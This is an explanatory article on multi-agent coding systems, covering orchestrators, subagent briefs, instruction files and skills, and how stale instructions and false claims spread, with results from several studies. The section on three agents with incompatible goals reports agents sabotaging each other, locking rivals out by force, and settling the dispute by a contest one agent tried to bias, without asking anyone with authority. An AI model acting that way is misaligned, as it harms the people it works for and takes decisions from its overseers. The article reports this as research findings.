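# Agent orchestrators at scale: how errors spread, and how prompts, skills and process documents are kept correct

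## Orchestrators, subagents and the texts that instruct them

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a file search or a command line, reads the result and chooses its next step until it has finished the task. Since 2025 several companies have sold agents that write and test software, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and these products can start other agents and give them work. An agent orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a job among other agents, called subagents, and combines their results.

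All of these agents work from instructions in ordinary language. A model keeps no memory of earlier jobs, so any information it needs about a company's code or habits must be supplied again as text. Both people and agents write this text. The effects of a mistake depend on which text contains it and which agents load that text.

### One job, from request to result

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to add refunds to the shop's payments service. The request first goes to a harness, the software around a model that loads its instructions, runs its tools and manages its context. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) defines the context as the complete input to a single model call. For the first call, the harness combines the coding agent's standard instructions, the project's own instructions, a list of stored procedures and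 the developer's request. It then adds the result of each tool call, so the context grows as the agent works.

The first agent acts as orchestrator. It sends one subagent to find where the shop's code handles payments, another to write the refund calculation, a third to write tests and a fourth to review the result. For each it writes a brief, which is the subagent's task description. Under the defaults that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, a subagent starts with a fresh context: it does not see the developer's conversation, the files the orchestrator has already read or the skills already in use. If the developer remarked along the way that a refund must never exceed the original charge, the subagent that writes the calculation learns this only if the brief repeats it or the code makes it plain. (Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.)

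Each subagent then runs its own loop and may read dozens of files, but it returns only its final report. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input, so every subagent involves at least two handoffs, the brief it receives and the report it returns. The orchestrator uses the first report to write later briefs, merges the finished pieces and answers the developer. It does not normally see anything a subagent leaves out of its report, because that information stays in the subagent's own context.

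Claude Code's subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, with up to 20 running at once and no limit on the total over a session. A developer's remark may therefore pass through three briefs before it reaches the agent that acts on it.

### Five kinds of written instruction

| Text | Who writes it | When it enters a context | Which agents see it | How long it lasts |
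|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The maker of the harness, or the developer who defines a custom subagent | At the start of a session | The one agent it belongs to | Until its author changes it |
| Instruction file (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | Developers, sometimes from a draft by an agent | At the start of every session on a project | The main agent and most subagents | Until someone edits the file |
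| Skill (a SKILL.md file, with or without attachments) | Developers, experts in a field, or agents | Description at the start, full text when a task calls for it | Description: agents that can use the skill. Full text: the agent that loads it | The file until someone edits it, the loaded copy for the session |
| Brief | The orchestrator | When a subagent starts | That subagent | One task |
| Process document (runbook, wiki page) | Staff, usually for other staff | When an agent looks it up | The agent that looks it up | Until someone edits the page |

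The instruction file has the widest reach of the five. Anthropic advises developers to add a line to CLAUDE.md when the model makes the same mistake twice, or when they find themselves retyping a correction from the last session. Claude Code loads these files from the working directory and every directory above it, and joins them into one text. If two files conflict, the model "may pick one arbitrarily". Codex also joins its files, starting from the top of the project. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, the file nearest the working directory overrides the others because it comes later in the prompt. By default, Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB. It rebuilds the combined text on every run.

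Competing tools share the AGENTS.md convention. Claude Code did not support AGENTS.md when Galster and colleagues examined it, but now reads the file by default in projects that have no CLAUDE.md.

Two exceptions matter for tracing errors. First, Claude Code's built-in subagents for exploring code and for planning start without the instruction file, to save time and money, and a developer can set a custom subagent to do the same. Second, when a long session fills the context, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Claude Code then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and inserts it again, but an instruction given only in conversation can disappear. A wrong line in the file can therefore remain after a correction made only in conversation is lost.

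Skills work differently, because most of their text stays out of the context until an agent needs it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a skill as a triple (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R is the set of attached resources such as reference texts and scripts, and C is the conditions under which an agent should use the skill. At startup the harness shows the model only each skill's name and a short description, which serves as C. Anthropic estimates that this takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model matches a task to the description, it loads M, and it opens the attachments in R only when a step requires them. Anthropic's engineers call this "progressive disclosure". It lets one agent have a large library of skills while using little of its context, but even a perfect procedure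 may never load if its description is misleading.

Once a skill has loaded, its text stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. According to Anthropic's skills documentation, Claude Code does not re-read the file on later turns. If a developer corrects a skill at noon, a session that loaded it at eleven keeps using the old copy until something invokes the skill again.

Skills and process documents differ mainly in where they are stored. Zhou and colleagues observe that a skill's main document can be a checklist or a standard operating procedure. But a skill is kept in a folder that the harness lists for the model, while a runbook is kept in a wiki, where an agent has to search for it. The runbook's author may not know that agents consult it.

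None of these texts binds a model the way a permission setting does. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". For a rule that must hold every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, likewise advises users to put enforceable boundaries in configuration and command rules where they can.

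### The instruction hierarchy

Text reaches a model from many sources, so developers train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the Chain of Command. Each instruction has an authority level, and the levels determine which instruction applies when two conflict. In the first version, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the order was platform (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever builds a product on the model and writes its system prompt), user, then tool. By default, the model was to treat quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data, and any instructions inside them "as information rather than instructions to follow". The second version added a level for guidelines and placed "untrusted text" at the bottom,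 according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

The ranking protects against hostile text, such as a web page with a hidden command to send someone a password. It protects much less against outdated text, because it sorts instructions by source without testing whether they are true. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, directly after the system prompt, so a wrong line in that file has the same rank as the developer's own words. The code itself arrives through a tool, at the lowest rank. A model can still treat the code as evidence, but the ranking does not specify how much that evidence should count against a standing instruction.

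A Claude Code subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal task direction. When the subagent reports back, the harness adds a header stating that any instructions or approvals in the report carry no authority from the user. A false statement of fact in the report can still do harm if the orchestrator believes it.

### How widely developers use these files

Galster and colleagues searched 32,564 established, actively maintained software projects on GitHub in early 2026 and found configuration files for coding agents in 2,853 of them, or about 9%. Of these, 2,586 had instruction files, 158 had skills and 131 defined their own subagents. Of the 601 skills in the sample, 85.5% were plain text with no attached scripts or references.

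In *GHAgentFiles*, a later and larger count, Cardoen, Mens and Decan examined the histories of 165,281 repositories up to 1 July 2026. They found instruction, skill or subagent files in 27,717, about 17%, and collected 142,294 file histories with 401,873 revisions. The files averaged 2.8 revisions each, counting the commit that created them, though many were only months old.

The two studies differ most on skills, which appear in about 6% of the projects that Galster and colleagues found with agent configuration and in 25% of those in the later dataset. The studies chose their repositories by different rules, so part of the gap may come from sampling. Growth probably explains much of the rest, since Cardoen and colleagues' timeline shows the number of skill files starting to rise quickly in November 2025. Both studies cover only public repositories, and practice inside companies may differ.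 The counts also don't measure how many of the files are correct or whether a correct file improves an agent's work.

### An outdated line about money

In the online shop example, the first developers stored prices as floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, and wrote in AGENTS.md: "Store all money amounts as floating-point numbers." The format is a poor fit for money because it stores numbers in binary, which cannot represent most decimal amounts exactly. In many programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. After some accounts failed to balance, the team switched to integer cents, so that $19.99 is stored as 1999. They updated the code, the database and the tests, but not AGENTS.md.

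The line is now a stale instruction, meaning one that was once correct, became wrong because something else changed, and is still in use. Suppose the subagent that writes the refund calculation follows it and records a refund as 19.99. The payment code counts in cents, so a customer owed $19.99 gets back about 20 cents. The subagent reports that it has stored refunds as floating-point numbers in line with project rules. The orchestrator's context now contains false text that the orchestrator treats as reliable, which is called context contamination. If the orchestrator repeats the claim in its brief to the subagent that writes the tests, those tests will expect the wrong format. When one agent's error passes into the work of agents that rely on its output, this is called error propagation.

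The reviewing subagent may not catch the mistake. OpenAI's Codex can take its review rules from AGENTS.md, and *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) presents using one file to guide both writing and reviewing code as an advantage. If a line in that file is stale, the author and reviewer share the mistake, and the reviewer may even object to code that correctly uses cents. If the shop runs Claude Code, the built-in exploring subagent starts without the instruction file. It would see only the code and could report integer cents, which would leave the orchestrator with two contradictory accounts.

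If AGENTS.md is correct but the orchestrator writes "store the refund in dollars" in a single brief, the mistake affects only that subagent's task and whatever builds on its output. The orchestrator writes the next brief from scratch and may well get it right. The stale line in AGENTS.md, by contrast, enters every task that loads the file. With 20 subagents running, it can be in 21 contexts at once, counting the orchestrator's, and later sessions will load it too. A developer who notices the bad refund and corrects the agent in conversation fixes only that session.

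Documentation debt is the recurring work caused by leaving a wrong document uncorrected, compared with the one-time work of fixing it. If n tasks a month load the wrong line, a share p of them involve money, and each of those takes c hours of rework, the debt is n × p × c hours a month. If the shop's agents run 1,500 tasks a month, one in fifty involves money, and each mistake takes an hour to find and undo, the line causes 30 hours of rework a month. Anyone who knew the line was wrong could delete it in a few minutes.

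## How errors enter when an orchestrator writes a task

The stale line about floating-point money misleads every agent that loads it. Even when every file is correct, an orchestrator can mislead a subagent by misstating the developer's request in the brief. The subagent usually cannot see the request, so it cannot check the brief against it.

In the shop's refund job, the orchestrator might drop the developer's limit on refunds when it summarizes the request. It might add an instruction the developer never gave, such as paying refunds as store credit, because many shops do that. It might write "refund the full amount" without saying whether the amount includes delivery. Or it might tell one subagent to leave the payments database unchanged and another to add a column to it. Each brief would look reasonable to the subagent that received it.

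### Details the user never gave

The most direct measurements are of added assumptions. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models answer factual questions when they search the web themselves and when they delegate the search. In the single-agent condition, one model searched and answered in a single context. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator had to split the request into single facts and send each to a subagent, which searched the web and returned only its final answer. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer from memory. In a fourth condition, the model had no tools. The orchestrator and its subagents ran on the same model, and the orchestrator could not search the web itself.

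The questions were about the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they received the prize, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products. Most requests were for several such facts at once. One set of facts dated from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, when their training data end, and another from after. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Newer models have since replaced all four. The table gives average accuracy across models and question types.

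| Condition | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Delegation made little difference to accuracy on older facts but lowered it by 9 to 11 percentage points on newer ones. Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, question type and period, and better in 10. Six of those 10 were among Qwen's eight combinations. GPT-5 lost the most. Its accuracy on growth rates for 2025 fell from 89% as a single agent to 43% under optional delegation and 35% under forced delegation. Some samples were small, with only 20 requests about books from 2026.

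Stojanovska and colleagues had another model compare the first brief about each book with the user's request to see how the orchestrators had changed the questions. The orchestrators often added an author or a medium, such as "novel" or "film". GPT-5 specified the medium in up to 98% of its briefs about older books. The orchestrators also added more to their briefs than single agents added to their search queries.

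These additions were often correct for older books, but much less often for books from 2026. Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 named a medium, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for newer ones. The rates fell from 69% to 22% for Qwen, from 64% to 0% for Claude and from 58% to 21% for gpt-oss. Whenever a delegating model added an author to a brief about one of the newer books, the author was wrong. As a single agent, GPT-5 got the medium right 63% of the time for the newer books, but Claude never did in either condition. Bad guesses about unfamiliar titles therefore don't come from delegation alone.

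The experiment covered only public facts, but an orchestrator could plausibly make the same mistake with a company's product code or the name of an internal service, because these are as unfamiliar to a model as a book published after its training.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

One of the requests included the title *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5's knowledge ended in September 2024, before the novel was published, but Lord Huron had released a song with the same title in 2015. In its brief, GPT-5 named the band and asked the subagent for the song's release year. The subagent searched and correctly returned 2015, but this answer was wrong for the user, who had asked about the book.

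The subagent did its task correctly, so a reviewer who compared its answer with its brief would find no fault. The mistake shows only when someone compares the brief with the user's request, which the subagent never saw. The orchestrator had both texts, but it had made the assumption itself. If it then used 2015 in a later brief, the mistake would spread to other agents, as the next section describes.

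Such a mistake can persist despite contrary evidence. *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5, as the orchestrator, asked its subagent for the year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. Although the novel appeared three times in its search results, the subagent still looked for a film and guessed 1913, which the orchestrator used as its final answer. A single agent can start from the same bad guess, but it has the original request, its own assumption and the search results in one context, so it can correct the guess at a later step.

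Forbidding orchestrators from adding anything to a task could prevent some errors, but it could also remove useful details. Stojanovska and colleagues did not test such a ban. In one of their examples, an orchestrator correctly added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book. A useful rule would have to allow what the orchestrator knows and forbid what it guesses, and the models' record on new books suggests that they are bad at telling the two apart.

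Altered questions explain only part of the loss. GPT-5 did worst on questions about growth rates, where web pages often blocked access. A single agent sees that a page is blocked and can try another source, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent reports it. Across the experiment, single agents answered about 73% of items correctly after a page blocked access, compared with 54% when delegation was forced and 52% when it was optional. When the researchers instructed subagents to report inaccessible pages, GPT-5 regained 8 or 9 of the 46 to 54 points it had lost. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss's accuracy by 8 or 9 points.

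### Handoffs that are missing, incomplete or too early

Looking up a publication year requires only one fact from each subagent. Office work is harder to hand over, because later steps depend on records and files that earlier steps produce. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, built a simulated company called EntCollabBench, with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only the tools its role permits, so every task requires at least one handover between departments. Whichever agent hands over part of a task writes the brief for it; there is no permanent orchestrator.

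The benchmark has 300 tasks, such as handling a support ticket or reviewing a purchase against company policy. Among 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best with 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53% and GPT-5.4 completed 42%. Yu and colleagues sorted the delegation failures they found in the transcripts into three kinds:

- **The agent never delegates.** A human resources agent, for example, handled its own part of a task but did not pass the email and the meeting to the agent responsible for them.
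- **The brief lacks information.** An agent asked the knowledge-base specialist to write or update an article but left out the article's text. The specialist asked for it, and the process ended without a reply.
- **The agent delegates at the wrong time.** A developer agent asked the testing agent to change a file on a branch, a separate line of work in a code repository, before creating the branch. The testing agent failed. The developer agent then created the branch but did not ask again.

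The third failure is sending a task too early, which can happen even when the brief contains every necessary detail. In the shop, an orchestrator could send a complete brief for the refund tests before the refund code existed.

Yu and colleagues do not report how often each of the three kinds occurs, but their results for individual roles suggest that handoffs matter. The knowledge-base specialist had the lowest pass rate of the operational agents, although it did considerably better when it started a task than when it received work from others. Its failures as a recipient often began with a missing delegation, incomplete content or a mistake earlier in the chain.

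In the same benchmark, one ambiguous term shows how agents can end up working on the wrong incident. An agent received a request to update incident INC_051. The company's system gives each incident both an ID and a number, and INC_051 was an ID. The agent entered it into a tool that searches by number, found nothing, concluded that the incident did not exist and created a new one, INC_101. Other agents then updated a personnel case, sent an email and scheduled a meeting, all connected to the wrong incident. Describing INC_051 in the brief as "the existing incident with this ID" would have made the mistake less likely.

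### Fourteen failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveys failures more broadly. Expert annotators read transcripts of multi-agent systems and drew up a list of failure modes, known as MAST. The paper's latest version applies MAST to 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks. On a small sample, the human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A model labelled most of the transcripts, so this figure does not measure the accuracy of the whole dataset.

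| Group | Failure mode | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
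| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
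| Verification | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The system-design group, which covers specification, accounts for 44.2% of the failures. That figure doesn't measure how many failures bad briefs cause, because the group also includes repeated steps and agents that don't know when to stop. Only 13.3% of failures involve an agent departing from its task or role description, and in those cases the description may have been sound. None of the 14 modes covers a subagent that faithfully follows a wrong brief, as in the case of *The Night We Met*. The closest is failing to ask for clarification, and the section on checks between agents considers whether more questions would help.

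Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair one of the systems, ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. They rewrote the role descriptions so that, for example, only an agent in a senior role could end a discussion. The success rate on about thirty small programming projects rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, so about two thirds still failed. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, it rose only from 89.6% to 90.3%. Changing the order in which agents worked and checked each other raised the success rate on the projects further, to 40.6%.

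The transcripts came from models in the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which newer models have superseded. The list of failure modes may stay accurate longer than the percentages, because better models can reduce some kinds of failure much more than others.

Which failures occur also depends on how the system is designed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adapts MAST to agents that each keep a private context. It leaves out repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations, which made up about a fifth of all failures in MAST, because they presuppose a process that the agents share. One of the modes it adds is "scope distortion", which it treats as a sharper form of disobeying the task specification. Claude Code's subagents fall between the two designs, since by default they keep separate contexts but work on the same project files.

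### Whether the orchestrator or the subagent causes the failure

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four systems, for research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval, each with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o for the subagents. They labelled failures by hand, attributing a failure to the orchestrator if it came from planning or choosing the wrong subagent, and to the subagent if it came from using a tool badly. The orchestrator was responsible for 67.7% of failures on average, ranging from about 64% in web browsing to 79% in document retrieval.

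Zhu and colleagues give one reason this figure may be too high. When a subagent makes a mistake, the orchestrator often notices and changes the plan, which gives it more to keep track of. If the orchestrator later loses track, the failure looks like its own, although a subagent's mistake led to it. The two labels also don't cover errors in instruction files, so an annotator who traced the shop's bad refund to AGENTS.md would still have to blame one of the agents.

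*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) seems to contradict this result. It found that the capability of the subagents matters more than that of the orchestrator. Its centralised systems had one orchestrator and three subagents, and the two roles could run on different models, which makes it possible to strengthen one role and observe how performance changes.

Zhu and colleagues identified which agent made the mistake, while the scaling study measured which agent is more worth improving. Suppose a system fails on 100 jobs, 68 because of the orchestrator and 32 because of subagents. Better subagents might prevent 25 of their own failures and 20 of the orchestrator's by noticing that a brief made no sense, or 45 in total. A better orchestrator might prevent only 30. The orchestrator would then cause most of the failures, but improving the subagents would prevent more of them.

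*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) is a closer comparison with the scaling study because it also varied the strength of each role, but it reached the opposite conclusion. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 with subagents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Making the subagents almost 20 times larger had practically no effect when the orchestrator reasoned at length before acting, but their size mattered more without that step.

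Longer reasoning does not help every orchestrator, however. In a separate test by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 as orchestrator got 30.2% of steps right with little reasoning and 25.1% with a lot. They think the score fell because the model's own reasoning text competes for its attention with the user's request and the subagents' reports. The best place to spend money on a stronger model therefore seems to depend on the models and the task, and none of these studies establishes a general rule.

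### Three agents with incompatible goals

When subagents have conflicting briefs, none of them can resolve the conflict by doing its own task well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model each had instructions to move the same Python backend, the server side of an application, to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

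The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. Outcomes differed sharply by model:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6:** Most runs ended by force or never settled. Dozens remained unresolved after four hours.
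- **Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview:** Most of the runs that settled did so within two hours. In some Mythos Preview runs, one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done, which led to a truce.
- **Claude Mythos 5:** 98% of runs ended in a truce, some of them also after an initial use of force.

The newest model was the most peaceful, but Anthropic did not find that models simply get better at cooperating as they become more capable in general. More capable models could also take forceful action faster, and the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

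The experiment had no orchestrator. The researchers wrote the contradictory instructions themselves, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Such contradictions could arise in practice if two developers start agents on the same project, or if an orchestrator forgets an earlier brief when it writes a new one. An orchestrator that could see all three tasks might catch the contradiction before work began, but the experiment did not test this.

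A truce also doesn't settle which language the backend should use. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losing agents abandoned the migrations their instructions called for. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour Rust. The contest ended the dispute, but the agents had chosen the backend's language without asking anyone with the authority to choose it.

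## How one error spreads through many agents

The damage from an error in a brief, report or instruction file depends on how much later work builds on it and whether any agent notices the error. Each step of that work can use the one before, or the work can fan out from one agent to many.

### The product rule

Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the job. If the steps fail independently, the job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, N independent steps that each succeed with probability p all succeed with probability pᴺ.

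*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the rule to give the length of the longest job that a model completes with probability s. That length is H = ln s / ln p steps, where p is the reliability per step. At 99% reliability per step, a model has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step job. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step job, so a small gain in reliability allows much longer jobs.

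Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fitted the results of early-2025 agents well on a set of research-engineering tasks. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

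The rule can be too pessimistic because it counts every mistake as fatal, but an agent that sees a failed test can often fix its code. The rule also treats mistakes as equally likely in every job, while real mistakes tend to cluster in the hard ones. Suppose that in half of the jobs every step succeeds, and in the other half each step has a 98% chance of success. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but about 57% of 100-step jobs finish without an error.

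It can also be too optimistic, because reliability may fall as a job goes on. A developer who measures 99% on single steps with correct inputs can't assume that step 80 of a real job will go as well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers put wrong outputs into its history. Most other evidence that early mistakes cause later ones is weaker, because a hard task can cause both.

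To allow for repair, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a model with three states. A job can be clean, contaminated by an error that the agent could still fix, or failed. Suppose a clean job has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated job has a 5% chance of failing for good. The share of jobs that have not failed after 100 steps then depends heavily on the repair rate:

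| Chance of repairing a contaminated job at each step | Jobs that have not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 77% |

Measured repair rates are low. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary computer programs in workflows of 60 or more steps. The researchers returned each agent to a point in one of its own failed runs, without a hint that anything was wrong. The strongest agents recovered in only 22% to 24% of cases and noticed the error in at most 38%. One of them, GPT-5.5, completed 85% of tasks when it started without an existing error. No agent recovered from a planning error without a hint.

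These figures probably understate how often agents repair mistakes, because the test used only failed runs and so would miss mistakes that agents fixed at once. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes that long jobs fail because agents rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, but calls its evidence on recovery preliminary.

### How a false claim passes from agent to agent

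The product rule describes a single line of steps. In a team, one output can have many readers, and an agent can read the same false claim several times. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a model similar to those used for epidemics.

The model follows one false claim through a network of agents. An agent has adopted the claim when its output states the claim or depends on it. If the agent mentions the claim only to reject it, that does not count. The model uses four quantities:

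- **sᵢ(t)** is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t.
- **aᵢⱼ** is 1 if agent i reads the output of agent j, and 0 if it does not.
- **β**, the propagation rate, is the probability that one agent with the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- **δ**, the recovery rate, is the probability that an agent with the claim drops it in one round, for example because it checks a source or forgets.

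Agent i reads the output of agent j, which has the claim with probability sⱼ(t) and, if it does, passes it on with probability β. Agent i therefore gets the claim from j in this round with probability β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t), and does not get it from j with probability 1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t).

If the agents that i reads act independently, the chance that none of them passes on the claim is the product of these terms. The chance that at least one does is 1 minus that product:

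fᵢ(t) = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))

Xie and colleagues call this the product-form infection function. With β = 0.5, an agent has a 50% chance of adopting the false claim after reading output from one agent that holds it, and a 75% chance after reading output from two.

At the next round, agent i has the claim if it already had it and did not recover, or if it did not have it and a colleague passed it on:

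sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) fᵢ(t)

Xie and colleagues estimate β at 0.67 and δ at 0 for a star, a network with one central agent. Suppose the shop's orchestrator is the central agent, or hub, and its messages include the claim that refunds are floating-point numbers. A worker that reads them has a 67% chance of adopting the claim in the first round. If it doesn't, it faces the same risk in the second round, so the total probability rises to 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.67, or 89%. After three rounds it is 96%.

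Recovery has a limited effect if the hub stays wrong, because a worker that corrects itself then reads the false claim again. With β = 0.67 and a recovery rate of δ = 20% per round, the worker's probability of being wrong settles at β / (β + δ), or 77%.

Xie and colleagues obtained the value 0.67 by planting a random codeword, such as a tag of letters and digits, in a team of five agents. They counted an agent as infected once its output contained the exact codeword. Agents cannot check or doubt a meaningless codeword, so the value does not measure how readily they believe a false statement. A real claim could spread faster or more slowly.

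The close fit between model and data is also weak evidence for the model. Each network ran for five rounds in 20 trials, and the fitting procedure adjusted two numbers to match four points on an average curve. The best-fitting value of β ranged from 0.37 when every agent read every other to 0.92 in a one-way chain, so β isn't a fixed property of the underlying language model.

### When a small error grows

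The same equations give a condition for early growth. At the start, every sᵢ is close to zero, so almost every agent can still adopt the claim and the factor 1 − sᵢ is close to 1. When the probabilities are this small, agents rarely get the claim from two colleagues at once, and the infection function is roughly the sum β Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t). The update becomes:

sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

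Each round removes a share δ of the existing error and adds new error in proportion to β and the number of connections. The network's spectral radius, ρ(A), summarises those connections in one number. Each round therefore multiplies the error by about (1 − δ) + βρ(A), so the error grows at first if **βρ(A) > δ**.

To see what the spectral radius measures, give every agent the number 1. In each round, replace each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. For five agents, it depends on how they are connected:

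- **Everyone reads everyone else:** Each agent adds up four numbers, so the numbers grow fourfold every round, and the spectral radius is 4.
- **A star with messages in both directions:** The hub adds up four numbers and each worker copies one. The numbers grow fourfold every two rounds, and the spectral radius is 2.
- **A one-way chain:** The first agent reads nobody, so its number becomes 0. The zero then moves down the chain until every number is 0, and the spectral radius is 0.

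With the fitted values, βρ(A) is 1.34 for the star and 1.48 for the network in which every agent reads every other agent. Both values exceed 1, the highest possible recovery probability δ, so raising δ can't prevent early growth in either network. Preventing it would require a lower β or fewer connections.

The condition for an error to grow is misleading for a one-way chain. There βρ(A) is 0, so it can never exceed δ, but an error can still travel from one end to the other. If the first agent in a chain of five is wrong and each agent passes the claim on with probability 0.92, the error reaches the last agent within four rounds 72% of the time. The condition doesn't capture this because the spectral radius measures how strongly an error feeds back on itself through loops, and a one-way chain has none.

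Xie and colleagues fit their model to a one-way chain without discussing this problem. They report how far βρ(A) exceeds δ only for a star and for a network in which every agent reads every other agent. When fitting the chain, they start all five agents at the same probability, the average adoption observed after the first round, so the fit never requires the model to reproduce an error's spread from the first agent to the last. They describe the growth condition as a rule of thumb for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction. For a pipeline, it makes more sense to multiply the probabilities that each link passes the error on.

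### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested how a meaningful claim spreads. In each of six frameworks for building multi-agent systems, they planted a plausible but outdated notice in the system-level instructions of the agent that starts the work. The notice was about moving a data source, and they counted how many agents used it in their output.

| Framework | Arrangement | Agents | Final adoption |
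|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Shared conversation | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Shared conversation | 3 | 100% |

In the chains, the claim spread one agent at a time. In the stars, adoption jumped once the hub had the claim and sent it to the workers. In the shared conversations, the claim reached every agent within three steps. Every team included an agent assigned to review the work, but the claim still spread.

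The experiment's planted claim resembles the shop's stale line about money because it was outdated rather than absurd. But system-level instructions strongly influence a model, so an outdated claim in an ordinary message might spread less. The experiment also used small teams. A stale line in AGENTS.md doesn't need to spread from agent to agent, because the harness gives it directly to the main agent and most subagents.

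The claim spread much further when it started in the hub than in a worker. Xie and colleagues repeated the test in the two star frameworks, planting the claim in either the hub or one worker. Adoption reached 100% in both frameworks when the claim started in the hub, but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started in a worker. In a team of four, one worker using the claim would make adoption 25%, so if the researchers counted adoption the same way as before, the worker often didn't use the claim even in its own output.

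A worker's error has to pass through the orchestrator before other workers can see it, while the orchestrator's own errors can reach all of them directly. This makes the orchestrator's mistakes especially harmful. In the systems that Zhu and colleagues labelled by hand, the orchestrator also made most of the mistakes.

Xie and colleagues argue that late corrections are harder because agents have already built on the false claim. As evidence, they counted how many rounds of work contained it before a correction arrived. The average was 1.0 round for a correction at step 2, 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 rounds at step 6. These numbers would rise with almost any error that persists, and they don't measure whether late corrections failed more often. They do indicate how much work someone would have to check again. (The paper also proposes a defence that tracks claims from message to message, which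 the next section covers.)

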